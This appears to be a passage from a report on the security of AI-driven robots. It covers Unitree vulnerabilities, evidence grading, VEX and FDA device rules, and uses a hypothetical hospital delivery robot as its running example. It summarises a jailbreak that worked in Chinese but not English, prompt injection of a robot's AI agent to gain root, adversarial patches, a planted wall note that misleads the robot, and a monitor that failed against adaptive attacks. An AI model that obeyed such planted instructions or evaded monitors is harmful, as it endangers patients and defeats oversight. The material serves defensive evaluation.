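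It is much less clear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. The abstract of a longer report by Mayoral-Vilches (2025), *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits to external servers. In the shorter paper, he and his co-authors acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They found microphones and a camera feeding the robot's internal network, and software able to stream video to a cloud service, which shows that the robot could send recordings but does not establish that it did.

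Their figures for the amount of data also leave a gap. One report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages

$$\frac{4{,}600 \times 8}{300} \approx 123 \text{ bits per second},$$

yet they give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may be the speed of a short burst, or the robot may have been sending something else. Ten minutes is long enough for only two or three reports, so a longer recording that accounted for every byte would be worth more than further argument about the robot's intentions.

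According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default. It said that once an owner connects one, the robot sends only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the owner's region. The recorded messages mostly fit that description, but they also included the torque of every joint, which many people wouldn't consider basic data.

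Sound, video and laser scans travel unencrypted inside the G1, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that another device on the same local network could collect them by listening to the traffic. This finding is less publicised but may matter more to a hospital, because patients' privacy would depend on who else was on its Wi-Fi, even if the robot sent nothing abroad.

The team also ran an AI hacking tool on the G1's processor. The tool mapped the robot's cloud connections and prepared logins, but the researchers withheld them on ethical grounds. The test therefore showed that a hijacked robot could scout Unitree's servers, but not that it could break into them. Alias Robotics develops the tool, and the paper recommends this kind of software as the remedy, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

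### Ten findings on the Go2

For *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (December 2025), Huang, Li and colleagues intercepted the Go2's wireless traffic, reverse-engineered its phone app, tested its cloud service and connected to its hardware ports.

| Layer | Findings |
|---|---|
| Wireless setup and connections | Shared encryption key; fixed login word; exposed Wi-Fi password; phone app that accepts any server certificate; default password for remote login |
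| AI model, phone app and cloud | Weaker safety filtering in Chinese than in English; phone app that passes on commands from other apps; cloud service that lets a stranger claim an unowned robot; cloud service that lets an attacker remove the rightful owner |
| Hardware ports | USB access that lets anyone copy or replace the firmware |

Only one of the ten vulnerabilities concerns the AI model. When the researchers asked the robot for insults and unsafe role play, it refused in English but complied in Chinese. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same trick might produce unsafe movement, but their example shows only speech. The default password lets anyone on the same network change the robot's control software, regardless of how the model behaves.

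Huang and colleagues call all ten findings previously undocumented, which is wrong for at least the first two, since Makris had already published the same encryption key and login word. Their work is still useful as independent confirmation. They describe the fifth finding inconsistently, as a default password in the detailed account and as a fallback to outdated Wi-Fi encryption in the overview. They mention no report to Unitree before publication.

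The AI model also matters to the robots' security. At the Chaos Communication Congress that same month, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit* that they had gained root access through prompt injection of the robots' AI agent. They also reported a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. A maker that tested the model and the operating system separately could easily miss the first attack, because it used the model to get into the computer underneath.

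### The G1 disclosure of August 2026

More flaws followed in February 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the encryption of firmware updates. An attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update, which a robot would then accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every current Unitree product, although nobody had published a way to insert an altered update into the delivery process. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes missing authentication in the Go2, which let an attacker plant a command that survived a reboot.

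On 27 August, Olivier Laflamme published two separate ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, the version for education and research. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes both in detail.

Exploiting CVE-2026-76639 requires access to the robot's local network. The robot accepted control messages without authentication, stored a key where any program could read it, and could save an uploaded chatbot file in a folder whose contents it would run.

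An attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts within Bluetooth range of the robot. The robot gave an encrypted copy of its key to any nearby device, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The service decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi settings, where unchecked input and a memory error (the software accepted more data than it had reserved space for) gave him root access.

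Paganini's description implies that each G1 now had its own key. If so, Unitree had replaced the shared key behind UniPwn with a better design, but that design relied on an ownership check that the cloud service didn't perform.

Unitree added that check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and had paid him $5,000 by 6 August. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. Unitree's response contrasted sharply with that of the previous year, but the repair was incomplete. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that no firmware release had been confirmed to fix either vulnerability when Laflamme published. A stranger's account could no longer be used to recover a robot's key, but owners could still recover the keys to their own robots. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware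 up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack and names no safe version.

Laflamme tried the technique on two robots in one room, which provided some experimental evidence of spread. This is more than the 2025 disclosure offered, but it is a weak basis for predicting spread in a warehouse with dozens of robots. The cloud repair should have made it harder for an attack to spread between robots with different owners. It may help less in a hospital whose forty robots all belong to one account, because an attacker who stole that account could presumably still request every key.

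Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). This is plausible because he gained root access on real hardware, but Paganini does not report any test in which Laflamme disabled collision detection and measured what the robot then did.

A week after Laflamme's disclosure, another robot maker, AgiBot, issued its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026). The policy covers AgiBot's humanoid, industrial, quadruped and cleaning robots and explains how to report a flaw, how the company will respond, and how the company and the reporter will coordinate publication. European law is also starting to require makers to report some flaws to the authorities.

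### What a buyer would have learned

Suppose the hospital had considered buying Unitree robots in early 2025 and had received an attack-surface disclosure first. The most useful entries would have been design facts that Unitree could know without testing: its robots shared a Bluetooth key, the Go2 came with a default password for remote login, and the G1 would send status reports to Unitree's servers. A competent buyer would have seen from the shared key alone that compromising one robot exposed the whole fleet. Unitree would also have had to disclose that it had no security contact.

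These questions are also easy to apply to other products. The delivery robot's maker can easily check the design to see whether all its robots share a key, whereas it is hard to predict whether a patch that fools one robot arm will also fool the delivery robot. Until the maker answers the question about the key, the Unitree result remains a literature-grounded vulnerability for the delivery robot.

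A disclosure would have helped less with the programming errors. If Unitree had known about the unchecked Wi-Fi input, it would presumably have fixed it instead of listing it. At best, the disclosure would have marked the Bluetooth service "untested", which would have given the hospital a reason to commission a test before letting the robot near patients.

The cloud flaw of 2026 would have been even harder to detect from documents alone. Unitree could truthfully have written that only its own servers could decrypt a robot's key. The hospital would have learned of the problem only if someone had tried to obtain the key from an account that didn't own the robot.

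Attacks can also be combined, as the camera shift and the delay were in Liu and Thapa Magar's simulation. Laflamme used his first vulnerability to locate a program in the G1's memory, which made the Bluetooth attack reliable. Outside testers therefore need permission to use what they learn at one entry point to attack another.

A firmware version number is also not enough to identify what was tested. In July 2026 a change to Unitree's cloud service altered how well every connected G1 resisted attacks by strangers, although the firmware stayed the same. A report that a robot with version 1.5.2 had withstood an attack would therefore mean little without the date of the test or the version of the cloud service. The same is true of tests on the delivery robot's model, which runs partly in the cloud.

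All this assumes that the entries are accurate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, and their table of features has a tick for the G1 under "No Hardcoded Secrets". But the same paper describes hard-coded keys that the G1 shares with other Unitree models. Security specialists can make this mistake even about a robot they have taken apart, so a hospital should ask for the evidence behind each tick.

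Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable, so a lack of published flaws in a more expensive robot may mean only that no outsider has examined it.

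## Grading each claim by how directly it was tested

A disclosure for the delivery robot might contain forty statements about security. Some would rest on a week of attacks in a real ward and others on a paper about someone else's robot arm, and a hospital could not tell from the wording which were which. Reviewers of scientific papers have the same problem. One group has developed a coding scheme for it, most of which a regulator could borrow.

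### A scheme for sorting results

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163 works about world models, networks that predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. A wrong prediction can lead to a dangerous movement, but few studies follow the whole chain from one to the other. The paper therefore records directness and outcome level separately for each result. Directness describes which part of the system the experiment isolated, and outcome level describes how close the measurement came to real operation.

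Suppose the delivery robot has a world model that predicts where people in the corridor will walk, and the maker claims that these predictions prevent collisions. The four categories of directness would sort the evidence for that claim like this:

| Category | What the experiment examined | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| E1, direct | The learned predictor, or its contribution to a decision | Compare the predicted paths of pedestrians with their actual paths |
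| E2, interface | A neighbouring part that could pass on a prediction error | Feed hand-written paths to the braking controller |
| E3, system | The whole robot, without separating out the predictor | Push a dummy into the corridor and see whether the robot stops |
| E4, background | No direct test of the claim | Cite a survey of pedestrian prediction |

The numbers are not a ranking of the evidence, as Wang and colleagues stress. A hospital would probably learn more about the risk of injury from the dummy test (E3) than from the comparison of paths (E1). But if a contact sensor in the bumper stopped the robot, the dummy test does not support the claim about predictions, and the maker could not use it to justify removing the bumper.

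Each result also gets one of four outcome levels:

- Model: the predictions or the internal picture of the scene are right or wrong.
- Planning: the robot ranks or chooses its plans differently.
- Behaviour: the robot completes the task, hits something, comes too close or recovers.
- Operation: people and monitors detect trouble, intervene, restore service and keep the robot safe through updates.

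Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. In the room-12 note example, the planning attack success rate (P-ASR) measures planning, and the execution attack success rate (E-ASR) measures behaviour. A month of driving a robot through a real hospital still yields only behaviour-level evidence if nobody measures how staff noticed faults or how long recovery took.

Wang and colleagues attach these labels to individual results. One paper can contain interface evidence from one experiment and system evidence from another, so "a peer-reviewed paper supports this" is too coarse for a disclosure.

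The scheme was designed for a literature review, and using it in regulation would be an extension. The main difficulty is that "direct" refers to the world model, not to any product. A well-conducted study of the predictor used in a rival's robot counts as E1 even if the study involved no delivery robot. A regulator would need to add a field for the product and version tested. It would also need someone to check the labels, because manufacturers, unlike literature reviewers, would be grading their own work.

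### Claims with blanks in them

The scheme also includes a template for stating what a study has shown. Wang and colleagues ask for the operating assumptions and the version, the thing that changed, the metric and test conditions, and the deepest level at which the study demonstrated a consequence. For the delivery robot, with invented details, a completed claim might read:

> Under normal ward lighting, with software version 4.2, the image filter reduces how often the robot leaves its planned route, measured as a share of 200 corridor runs with a printed patch in view. The tests demonstrated consequences only up to the level of the robot's behaviour.

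If any field is empty, Wang and colleagues mark the claim "incomplete" and do not upgrade it by interpretation. An assessor following this rule would send back the claim "our robot resists adversarial patches" rather than assume, as most readers will, that the company means the current version, a sensible selection of patches and the real robot.

The template has no separate field for the attacker, which security claims need. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues ask for the attacker's objective, point of access, knowledge, capability and budget, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and whether the attacker persists and adapts. A disclosure should include these details in the claim itself. The completed example above omits most of them, including who designed the patches and whether that person knew about the filter.

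Wang and colleagues set two further limits on what a test can support. They do not accept a study that tries only a fixed disturbance against a fixed defence as evidence of resistance to someone who knows the defence or can keep trying. They also do not accept results under random corruption as evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker. For example, a robot that copes with grainy images from a cheap camera has passed a useful test of reliability, and the maker should classify the result that way.

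### VEX and the limits of a yes-or-no status

Software security already has a format for stating whether a published weakness affects a particular product. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement is a machine-readable record that assigns one status to a product, or to a group of products, for one vulnerability. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the basic rules. Under CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), the author must choose one of four statuses:

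- Not affected: owners need to do nothing about this vulnerability.
- Affected: the product has the problem, and the author must add a statement of what to do about it.
- Fixed: the product contains a repair.
- Under investigation: the author has not yet reached a conclusion.

An author who chooses "not affected" has to explain why, either in their own words or with one of five standard justifications: the product lacks the component, the component lacks the vulnerable code, the product never runs that code, an attacker cannot control it, or built-in protection already blocks the attack.

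The format saves a great deal of work. A product can contain hundreds of bought-in components with published flaws, and *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components cannot be exploited in the finished product. If the delivery robot contains none of Unitree's firmware, its maker could answer the Unitree entries quickly, for example by marking the unchecked Wi-Fi script "not affected" and giving "component not present" as the reason.

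In the same example, a true statement could still mislead. Suppose the maker wrote its own Bluetooth software but gave all its robots one shared key. The maker could correctly answer "not affected" to the CVE entry for Unitree's shared key, because that entry concerns Unitree's firmware. The hospital's robots would still have the same weakness, but no CVE identifier would cover it.

A VEX document need not list every product or vulnerability, and CISA specifies that readers must not assume any status the author has not stated. Disclosures for embodied AI ought to copy this rule. VEX also lets authors identify a product by a range of versions, a date range or a cryptographic fingerprint of a file, so a maker could identify the model weights and the period during which a cloud service ran in a given form.

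The first problem with a learned model is that the statuses may not distinguish one robot from another. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, has a note on models trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. In it, CERT/CC treats forced misclassification as a vulnerability in the algorithm, and warns that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it. Taken literally, this makes every robot with a VLA permanently "affected", so a hospital can't use that status to choose between two of them.

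A learned model's weakness is a matter of degree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a patch diverts the delivery robot in 40% of runs, and that a new filter reduces this to 2%. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance that CISA has since moved to its archive, lets a maker cite built-in protection as grounds for "not affected" only if the protection completely prevents exploitation by known routes and an attacker can't subvert it. The filter doesn't qualify because it still fails in 2% of runs, so the robot stays "affected", the same status as a rival with no filter. The maker can put the 2% in an optional free-text note, but a program that compares products by status won't take the note into account.

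VEX has no status for "untested" either, since "under investigation" suggests that somebody is working on the question. Each statement concerns one vulnerability, so the 2022 guidance excludes chained attacks involving future or unknown risks. But attackers of real robots combine weaknesses, as Laflamme did on the G1.

Radanliev and colleagues quote the view that VEX cannot describe a vulnerability without an existing identifier. CISA's rules are looser and would let a maker create one for "printed patch at the pharmacy counter", but nobody else would use it. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), which compared programs that generate these records, counted two tools as agreeing only if they gave the same identifier for the same vulnerability in the same product. Private identifiers would prevent that kind of matching between manufacturers. A public catalogue of model weaknesses would solve this, though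 not the problem of degree. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) considered, as a thought experiment, giving machine-learning flaws CVE identifiers.

Some researchers are trying to make the format less static. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) splits "affected" into "mitigated" and "requires review", which would at least distinguish the robot with the filter from the robot without one. Radanliev and colleagues combine the list of components with records of what the software did when it ran. On synthetic workloads, their method cut false alarms by up to 42% compared with simple matching against vulnerability lists, and it changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved AI-specific parts. They present this as evidence that the approach is feasible. The workloads were software agents in controlled containers, so the figures don't show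 how well the method would work on a physical robot.

Whether VEX statements can be trusted is a separate problem, and it would remain in any new regime that used them. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats publication as a business decision for most suppliers. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) summarises a summit on government software supply chains, where participants pointed out that large companies have an interest in showing that vulnerabilities do not matter to their own products. One participant wanted audits, and several wanted a public record of VEX statements that had turned out to be wrong. A public record seems inexpensive and rather useful, because a hospital that can't rerun a manufacturer's tests could still look up how often that manufacturer's earlier statements were wrong.

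For conventional software, then, the maker should use VEX as it is. For the model, the disclosure has to report measurements.

### What a validation test has to report

The version comes first, and for a robot that means the software, the model weights, the sensors, the safety controller and the state of any cloud service on the day of the test. Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, so makers need a quick way to see whether an update has changed anything important. Wang and colleagues offer one. Let $G(M, z_t, \mathcal{A}_t)$ be the list of safety-relevant relations that a model $M$ produces in situation $z_t$ for the available plans $\mathcal{A}_t$, such as which plans count as feasible and which is safest. For an updated model $M'$,

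$$\mathrm{DCE}(M,M') = \mathbf{1}\left[G(M,z_t,\mathcal{A}_t) \neq G(M',z_t,\mathcal{A}_t)\right].$$

This "decision-critical error" equals 1 if the update changes any of those relations and 0 otherwise. The maker could run versions 4.2 and 4.3 on the same 10,000 recorded scenes and count the scenes that score 1. A high count would show that the old test results no longer apply. A count of zero would be weaker evidence that they still do, because ordinary recordings contain no attacks.

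The report must also state what the attacker could do and how hard they tried. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) disturbed the camera images of several robot models in simulation. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT, which *LIBERO-Plus* also covered, depended heavily on the attacker's budget.

| Disturbance to the image | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5% |
| Trial-and-error search with 100 queries and no access to the model's internals | 95.5% |
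| Strong random noise | 89.0% |
| One-step attack with full access to the model | 83.5% |
| Ten-step attack with full access and the same limit on pixel changes | 18.2% |

The last two attackers had the same knowledge and could change each pixel by the same small amount, but one used about ten times as much computation. A maker who stopped after the one-step attack could truthfully report that the model kept most of its performance against an attacker with full access, and the hospital would have no reason to expect the figure in the bottom row.

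The low figure comes from attacks that alter the digital image directly, and Trinh and colleagues warn that failure under them does not show that the same disturbance would work physically. They use the attacks to diagnose how small the model's safety margin is. Testers have to print something and put it in front of the robot to find out whether a visitor could exploit that margin with a sheet of paper. Any claim about a ward therefore needs physical trials, with the real cameras and with the collision check and emergency stop switched on. A second set of trials with those safeguards off would show how much the model contributes by itself.

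Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that compares a robot's written plan with its movements and raises an alarm if they disagree. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen attacked run than to a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored 0.996 against a naive attack but 0.493 against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence in order to evade it. Work on language models in 2025, such as *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that published defences that had looked strong often failed once attackers adapted to them.

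The package should record what the testers knew about the defence, how long they worked and what they tried. Testing against known attacks is a reasonable first step, but from that alone a hospital can learn only how the robot fares against attackers who use published methods and haven't studied the product itself.

A robot that never moves would withstand any printed patch, so the report also needs the robot's success rate at ordinary tasks and its rate of needless stops, both measured with the defence on. Trinh and colleagues compared monitors at matched false-alarm rates so that a monitor couldn't look good merely by going off constantly. They then combined the plan monitor with one that looks for abnormal movements. Under the ten-step attack, no weighting of the two raised the robot's task success above its level with no defence.

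The same part of the report should also cover delay. Testers should measure how much delay the defence adds on the product's own computer, since a laboratory workstation may be several times faster.

### A model that passed in one simulator and failed in another

Physical trials are slow and can break things, so makers will always want to do most of their testing in simulation. But a high score in simulation may not carry over to other tasks and simulators. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a single-author preprint from the South Korean company AgentAI, reports an example. Kim trained GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, further on one group of LIBERO tasks, and the model succeeded 97.65% of the time on those tasks in a simulator called MuJoCo. With the same weights, it failed all 68 industrial pick-and-place scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Each time, the gripper closed without touching the object.

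Kim's details don't support describing this as a gap between simulators, measured on one model with everything else held constant. Kim says in one passage that the environment, camera, language and starting conditions stayed fixed, but later lists differences in object shapes, workspace layouts and camera placement. The model takes two camera views, one from the front and one from the wrist, but the description of the Isaac Sim set-up mentions only a single screen-capture camera. Kim also tested six other VLA entries, and all of them scored zero, even with ordinary lighting and the object in the middle. This could mean that something was wrong in the connection between the models and the simulator.

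Kim rules this out because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But a script that calculates joint angles presumably doesn't use the camera images, so it would succeed even if the images were useless to a VLA.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the simulator. It is still a serious warning for anyone who relies on benchmark scores, because the possible causes, such as lighting, object shapes, camera position or a missing view, will also differ between a simulator and a hospital. A maker who reports a simulated result should include the simulator and its settings in the test conditions, and should run a sample of the same scenarios on the physical robot to check whether the results match.

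ROBOGATE also includes a pass-or-fail gate for robots. To pass, a model must meet five conditions together: grasp successfully in at least 92% of runs, take at most 1.1 times as long as a baseline controller, drop at most 3% of objects, miss at most 1.2 times as many grasps as the baseline, and never collide. Joint thresholds are sensible because they stop a maker from offsetting poor results on one measure with good results on another. Kim's separate "confidence score" allows this because it adds the measures together. The further-trained GR00T got 49 points out of 100 for finishing quickly and hitting nothing, although it never grasped an object.

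### What a clean run of trials proves

The gate requires zero collisions, but zero in ten runs is much weaker evidence than zero in ten thousand. In their survey of robot safety, Kim and colleagues distinguish formal, statistical and empirical evidence. A formal proof might establish that the delivery robot stops within one metre, given its top speed, its load and the grip of the floor, but the proof no longer applies if spilled water reduces that grip. Statistical evidence bounds the probability of a failure under stated assumptions. Empirical evidence covers only what happened in the tests. A series of trials without collisions is empirical evidence, and a short calculation can turn it into statistical evidence if the assumptions hold.

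Suppose each trial fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 60 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 5%, and with 300 it is close to 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, testers would see 300 clean runs in a row less than one time in twenty. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. To get the bound below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

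A 1% bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures across a fleet. If forty robots each passed a patch 25 times a day (invented figures), a 1% failure rate would mean ten failures a day. Makers are tempted to get large numbers of test runs from simulation because it is fast. Kim's 30,000 simulated runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation. If none of 30,000 runs failed, the bound would be one in ten thousand, but it would apply only to the simulator.

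Testers can easily overstate how independent their runs are. Three hundred runs past the same patch, in the same corridor on the same afternoon, repeat one condition 300 times, so they provide a lot of evidence about that patch at that hour but very little about patches in general. Testers should vary the patch, the light, the robot's speed and the position of people nearby, and report the number of distinct combinations tested alongside the total number of runs.

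The bound also depends on where the trials came from. Kim's scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. If those had been random draws from the conditions it would meet at work, the bound on its failure rate would be $3/68$, or about 4.4%. But when Kim drew 10,000 sets of conditions from a wide range of friction, weight, size and position error, a scripted controller on the same type of arm failed 66.7% of the time. It succeeded less than 10% of the time on the slipperiest objects and more than 70% of the time on those with the best grip. The two results are consistent because the 68 scenarios were not a sample from that wide range.

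An attacker doesn't draw conditions at random. Write $p(c)$ for the failure rate under condition $c$, and suppose testers draw their conditions from a distribution $D$. The 3/n bound applies to the average,

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\left[p(c)\right],$$

while an attacker who finds the worst condition within reach gets $\max_c p(c)$. These can be as far apart as 0 and 1. Imagine that one printed pattern in 10,000 always diverts the delivery robot and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 0.01%. Testers who try 300 random patterns will miss the bad one about 97% of the time, and they will then correctly report an upper bound of 1%. An attacker who finds the pattern by practising on a related public model will succeed on every attempt.

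More random trials barely help find the bad pattern. Testing 3,000 patterns instead of 300 still leaves a 74% chance of missing it. A skilled tester who searches for it deliberately, with the knowledge an attacker could have, may find it in a day. If the search fails, an honest report describes the search. The tester can then apply the 3/n bound to repeated runs with the strongest pattern found, provided the entry states that the bound covers only that pattern.

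### A ledger for the hospital robot

The grades and the arithmetic can go together in a short ledger with one row for each claim. All the numbers and test results below are invented.

| Entry point and attack | Status | Evidence (invented) | What the hospital can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch beside the pharmacy counter, aimed at the arm | Published elsewhere and untested | Attacks on other robot models, mostly in simulation; no trials on this robot | The weakness is plausible, at an unknown rate |
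| Note on a ward wall with a false delivery instruction | Tested and vulnerable | Version 4.2 in a real ward; robot reached the wrong room in 15 of 100 runs | The attack works, at a rate of roughly 9% to 23% under these conditions |
| Printed patch on a corridor wall | Tested and resistant within limits | Version 4.2 in a real corridor; no departures from the route with 200 different patches, or in 60 runs with the best patch from a ten-day adaptive search | The rate is below about 1.5% for patches drawn in the same way, and below about 5% for that best patch |
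| False messages from the hospital's lift controller | No evidence either way | No published attack found on a comparable link; no trials | Nothing |

The entry for the corridor patch needs a few more facts before anyone can judge it. Suppose the testers also ran 300 ordinary deliveries with the image filter on. The robot completed 291 of them, or 97%, and stopped needlessly in six. The filter added 40 milliseconds to each decision. The two people who carried out the ten-day search had the filter's source code but not the final model weights. These details make the claim complete by Wang and colleagues' standard, and a hospital that expects better-equipped attackers can see what the tests did not cover.

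The corridor and wall-note tests measured the behaviour of the whole robot, so both are system evidence (E3) at the behaviour level. Neither measured how quickly a nurse would notice a robot in the wrong room. A hospital concerned about lost medicines might ask for that operational test before asking for more patch tests.

Nobody has tested the counter patch or the lift link on this robot. The counter test is more urgent because an attacker can start from the published work on patches. The lift link may be secure or easy to attack, so a small exploratory test there would be more useful than a tenth repetition of the corridor trial.

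A single score for the whole ledger would hide how directly each claim was tested. An attacker needs only one entry point, so 260 clean runs in the corridor do not offset the note on the wall.

The statuses should also change differently over time. When the maker releases version 4.3, the corridor entry should go back to "untested on this version" until someone repeats the trial or shows why the update could not have affected it. The wall note should stay "vulnerable" by default. A single successful attack establishes a weakness, but no number of failed attacks can rule one out, so any claim of resistance needs new evidence after an update. If a university publishes an attack on lift controllers next spring, that row moves to "published elsewhere and untested" even though the robot has not changed.

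Translating the ledger into VEX would lose most of it. The wall note fits "affected", and the maker would have to add an instruction, perhaps to keep the medicine drawer locked until a nurse at the right bed opens it with a badge. The maker would be tempted to mark the corridor patch "not affected", which the evidence does not justify. VEX has no suitable status for the counter patch or the lift link, so the maker would most likely leave them out. Before the wall note could move to "fixed", someone would have to write new notes designed to get around the fix and try them on the robot, since the fix was built to stop the old ones.

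## Medical devices: the security file required before sale in the United States

Before selling a new infusion pump, patient monitor or other connected medical device in the United States, a manufacturer already has to submit a security file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the device may go on the market. The file covers much of what the delivery robot's ledger covered and adds other items, such as a plan for repairing flaws after sale.

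### What the law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires a security file before a "cyber device" can be sold in the United States. Congress added the section in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. A cyber device is a medical device that contains software the maker has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

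The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. Its compliance guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), counts a device as able to connect if it has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a USB socket or a serial port, even if the maker never intended it to go online. A pump with no network function but with a USB port for service technicians is therefore a cyber device.

The maker of a cyber device has three duties:

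- It must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including procedures for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.
- It must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must supply patches.
- It must submit a software bill of materials (SBOM), the list of software components in the product.

The FDA may add requirements by regulation and may exempt certain types of device. "Related systems" include the maker's update servers and the device's connections to hospital networks. This wording is useful for robots because one of the 2026 Unitree flaws was a missing ownership check in the company's cloud service.

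The duties apply when a maker asks for permission to sell a device, which it can do by several routes. In one, known as 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale. Some simple devices need no submission, so their makers have no file to send. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that a device authorised before the law took effect comes under it only when its maker changes the device in a way that needs a new review. Many older devices can therefore stay in use without a file.

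### What happens if something is missing

The FDA puts an electronic 510(k) submission on hold at technical screening if its cybersecurity section is incomplete. In 2023 the agency at first promised to work with makers during the review to fill gaps, but since 1 October of that year it has expected complete submissions.

The FDA can refuse to clear a device even if its security file is complete. Its example is alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. Reviewers may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, the agency would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate, and the maker could not sell it by that route. After sale, failing to maintain the required security processes or supply the required patches is a prohibited act under the statute. Inadequate security information in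 the labelling can also make a device "misbranded", which is a separate violation.

Most of the file's contents, however, are recommendations. Section 524B doesn't mention threat models or penetration tests. The FDA recommends them in its guidance, and it issued the current version on 3 February 2026, mainly to match new rules on quality management. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. But a maker who omits the penetration test still has to persuade the FDA's reviewers that the device is reasonably secure, which limits the choice in practice.

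### The contents of the file

| Item | Status | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Recommended | How someone might attack this device and the systems around it |
| Risk assessment | Recommended | How easily someone could exploit each weakness, and how badly patients could be hurt |
| SBOM | Required by statute | Software components, with no verdict on their security |
| Known-vulnerability assessment | Recommended | Weaknesses already known in the device or its components |
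| Architecture views | Recommended | Connections, trust boundaries and protections in the design |
| Security tests and penetration-test report | Recommended | Results measured on this device |
| Security labelling | Contents recommended | What the hospital needs to install and run the device securely |
| Plan for vulnerabilities and updates | Required by statute | What the maker will do after sale |

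Only the test reports can show validated robustness. The known-vulnerability assessment is the main place to report weaknesses that others have already found. The two statutory documents in the table, the SBOM and the plan, contain no attack results, so a maker could supply both without anyone having tried to break into the device. The FDA can ask for tests because the statute requires reasonable assurance.

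### Threats and risks

The threat model should cover the device's whole life, from the supply chain through maintenance to disposal, and state its assumptions. The FDA suggests assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can alter, drop and replay messages on them.

Assuming the network is hostile would help with the delivery robot's lift link, for which the ledger had no evidence either way. The designer could make the robot check where a lift message came from without waiting for a published attack, and testers would only have to find out whether the check works.

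The risk assessment judges how easily someone could exploit each threat, before and after the maker adds protection. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a cyber incident from past data or models, so it asks about exploitability instead of probability. Attack success rates are still useful in this assessment. The wall-note trial measures how often that attack works once somebody tries it, but not how many visitors will try.

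The agency also wants makers to assess security risks separately from safety risks. Suppose a monitor freezes once in a few thousand hours, when two messages arrive in an unusual order. A safety engineer might accept that, but an attacker who finds the bug can send those two messages all day. Under the agency's approach, makers should therefore reconsider each known bug they have decided not to fix and assess how someone could exploit it deliberately.

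### Components and known weaknesses

The SBOM helps when somebody publishes a flaw in a component that many products share. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two groups of vulnerabilities in common third-party components that raised safety concerns about a broad range of devices. A hospital with machine-readable SBOMs can search them for the affected component instead of writing to every manufacturer and waiting for replies.

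Besides the usual name and version of each component, the agency asks whether the supplier still maintains it and when support ends. This matters because a hospital may keep a device longer than a software company supports one of its parts.

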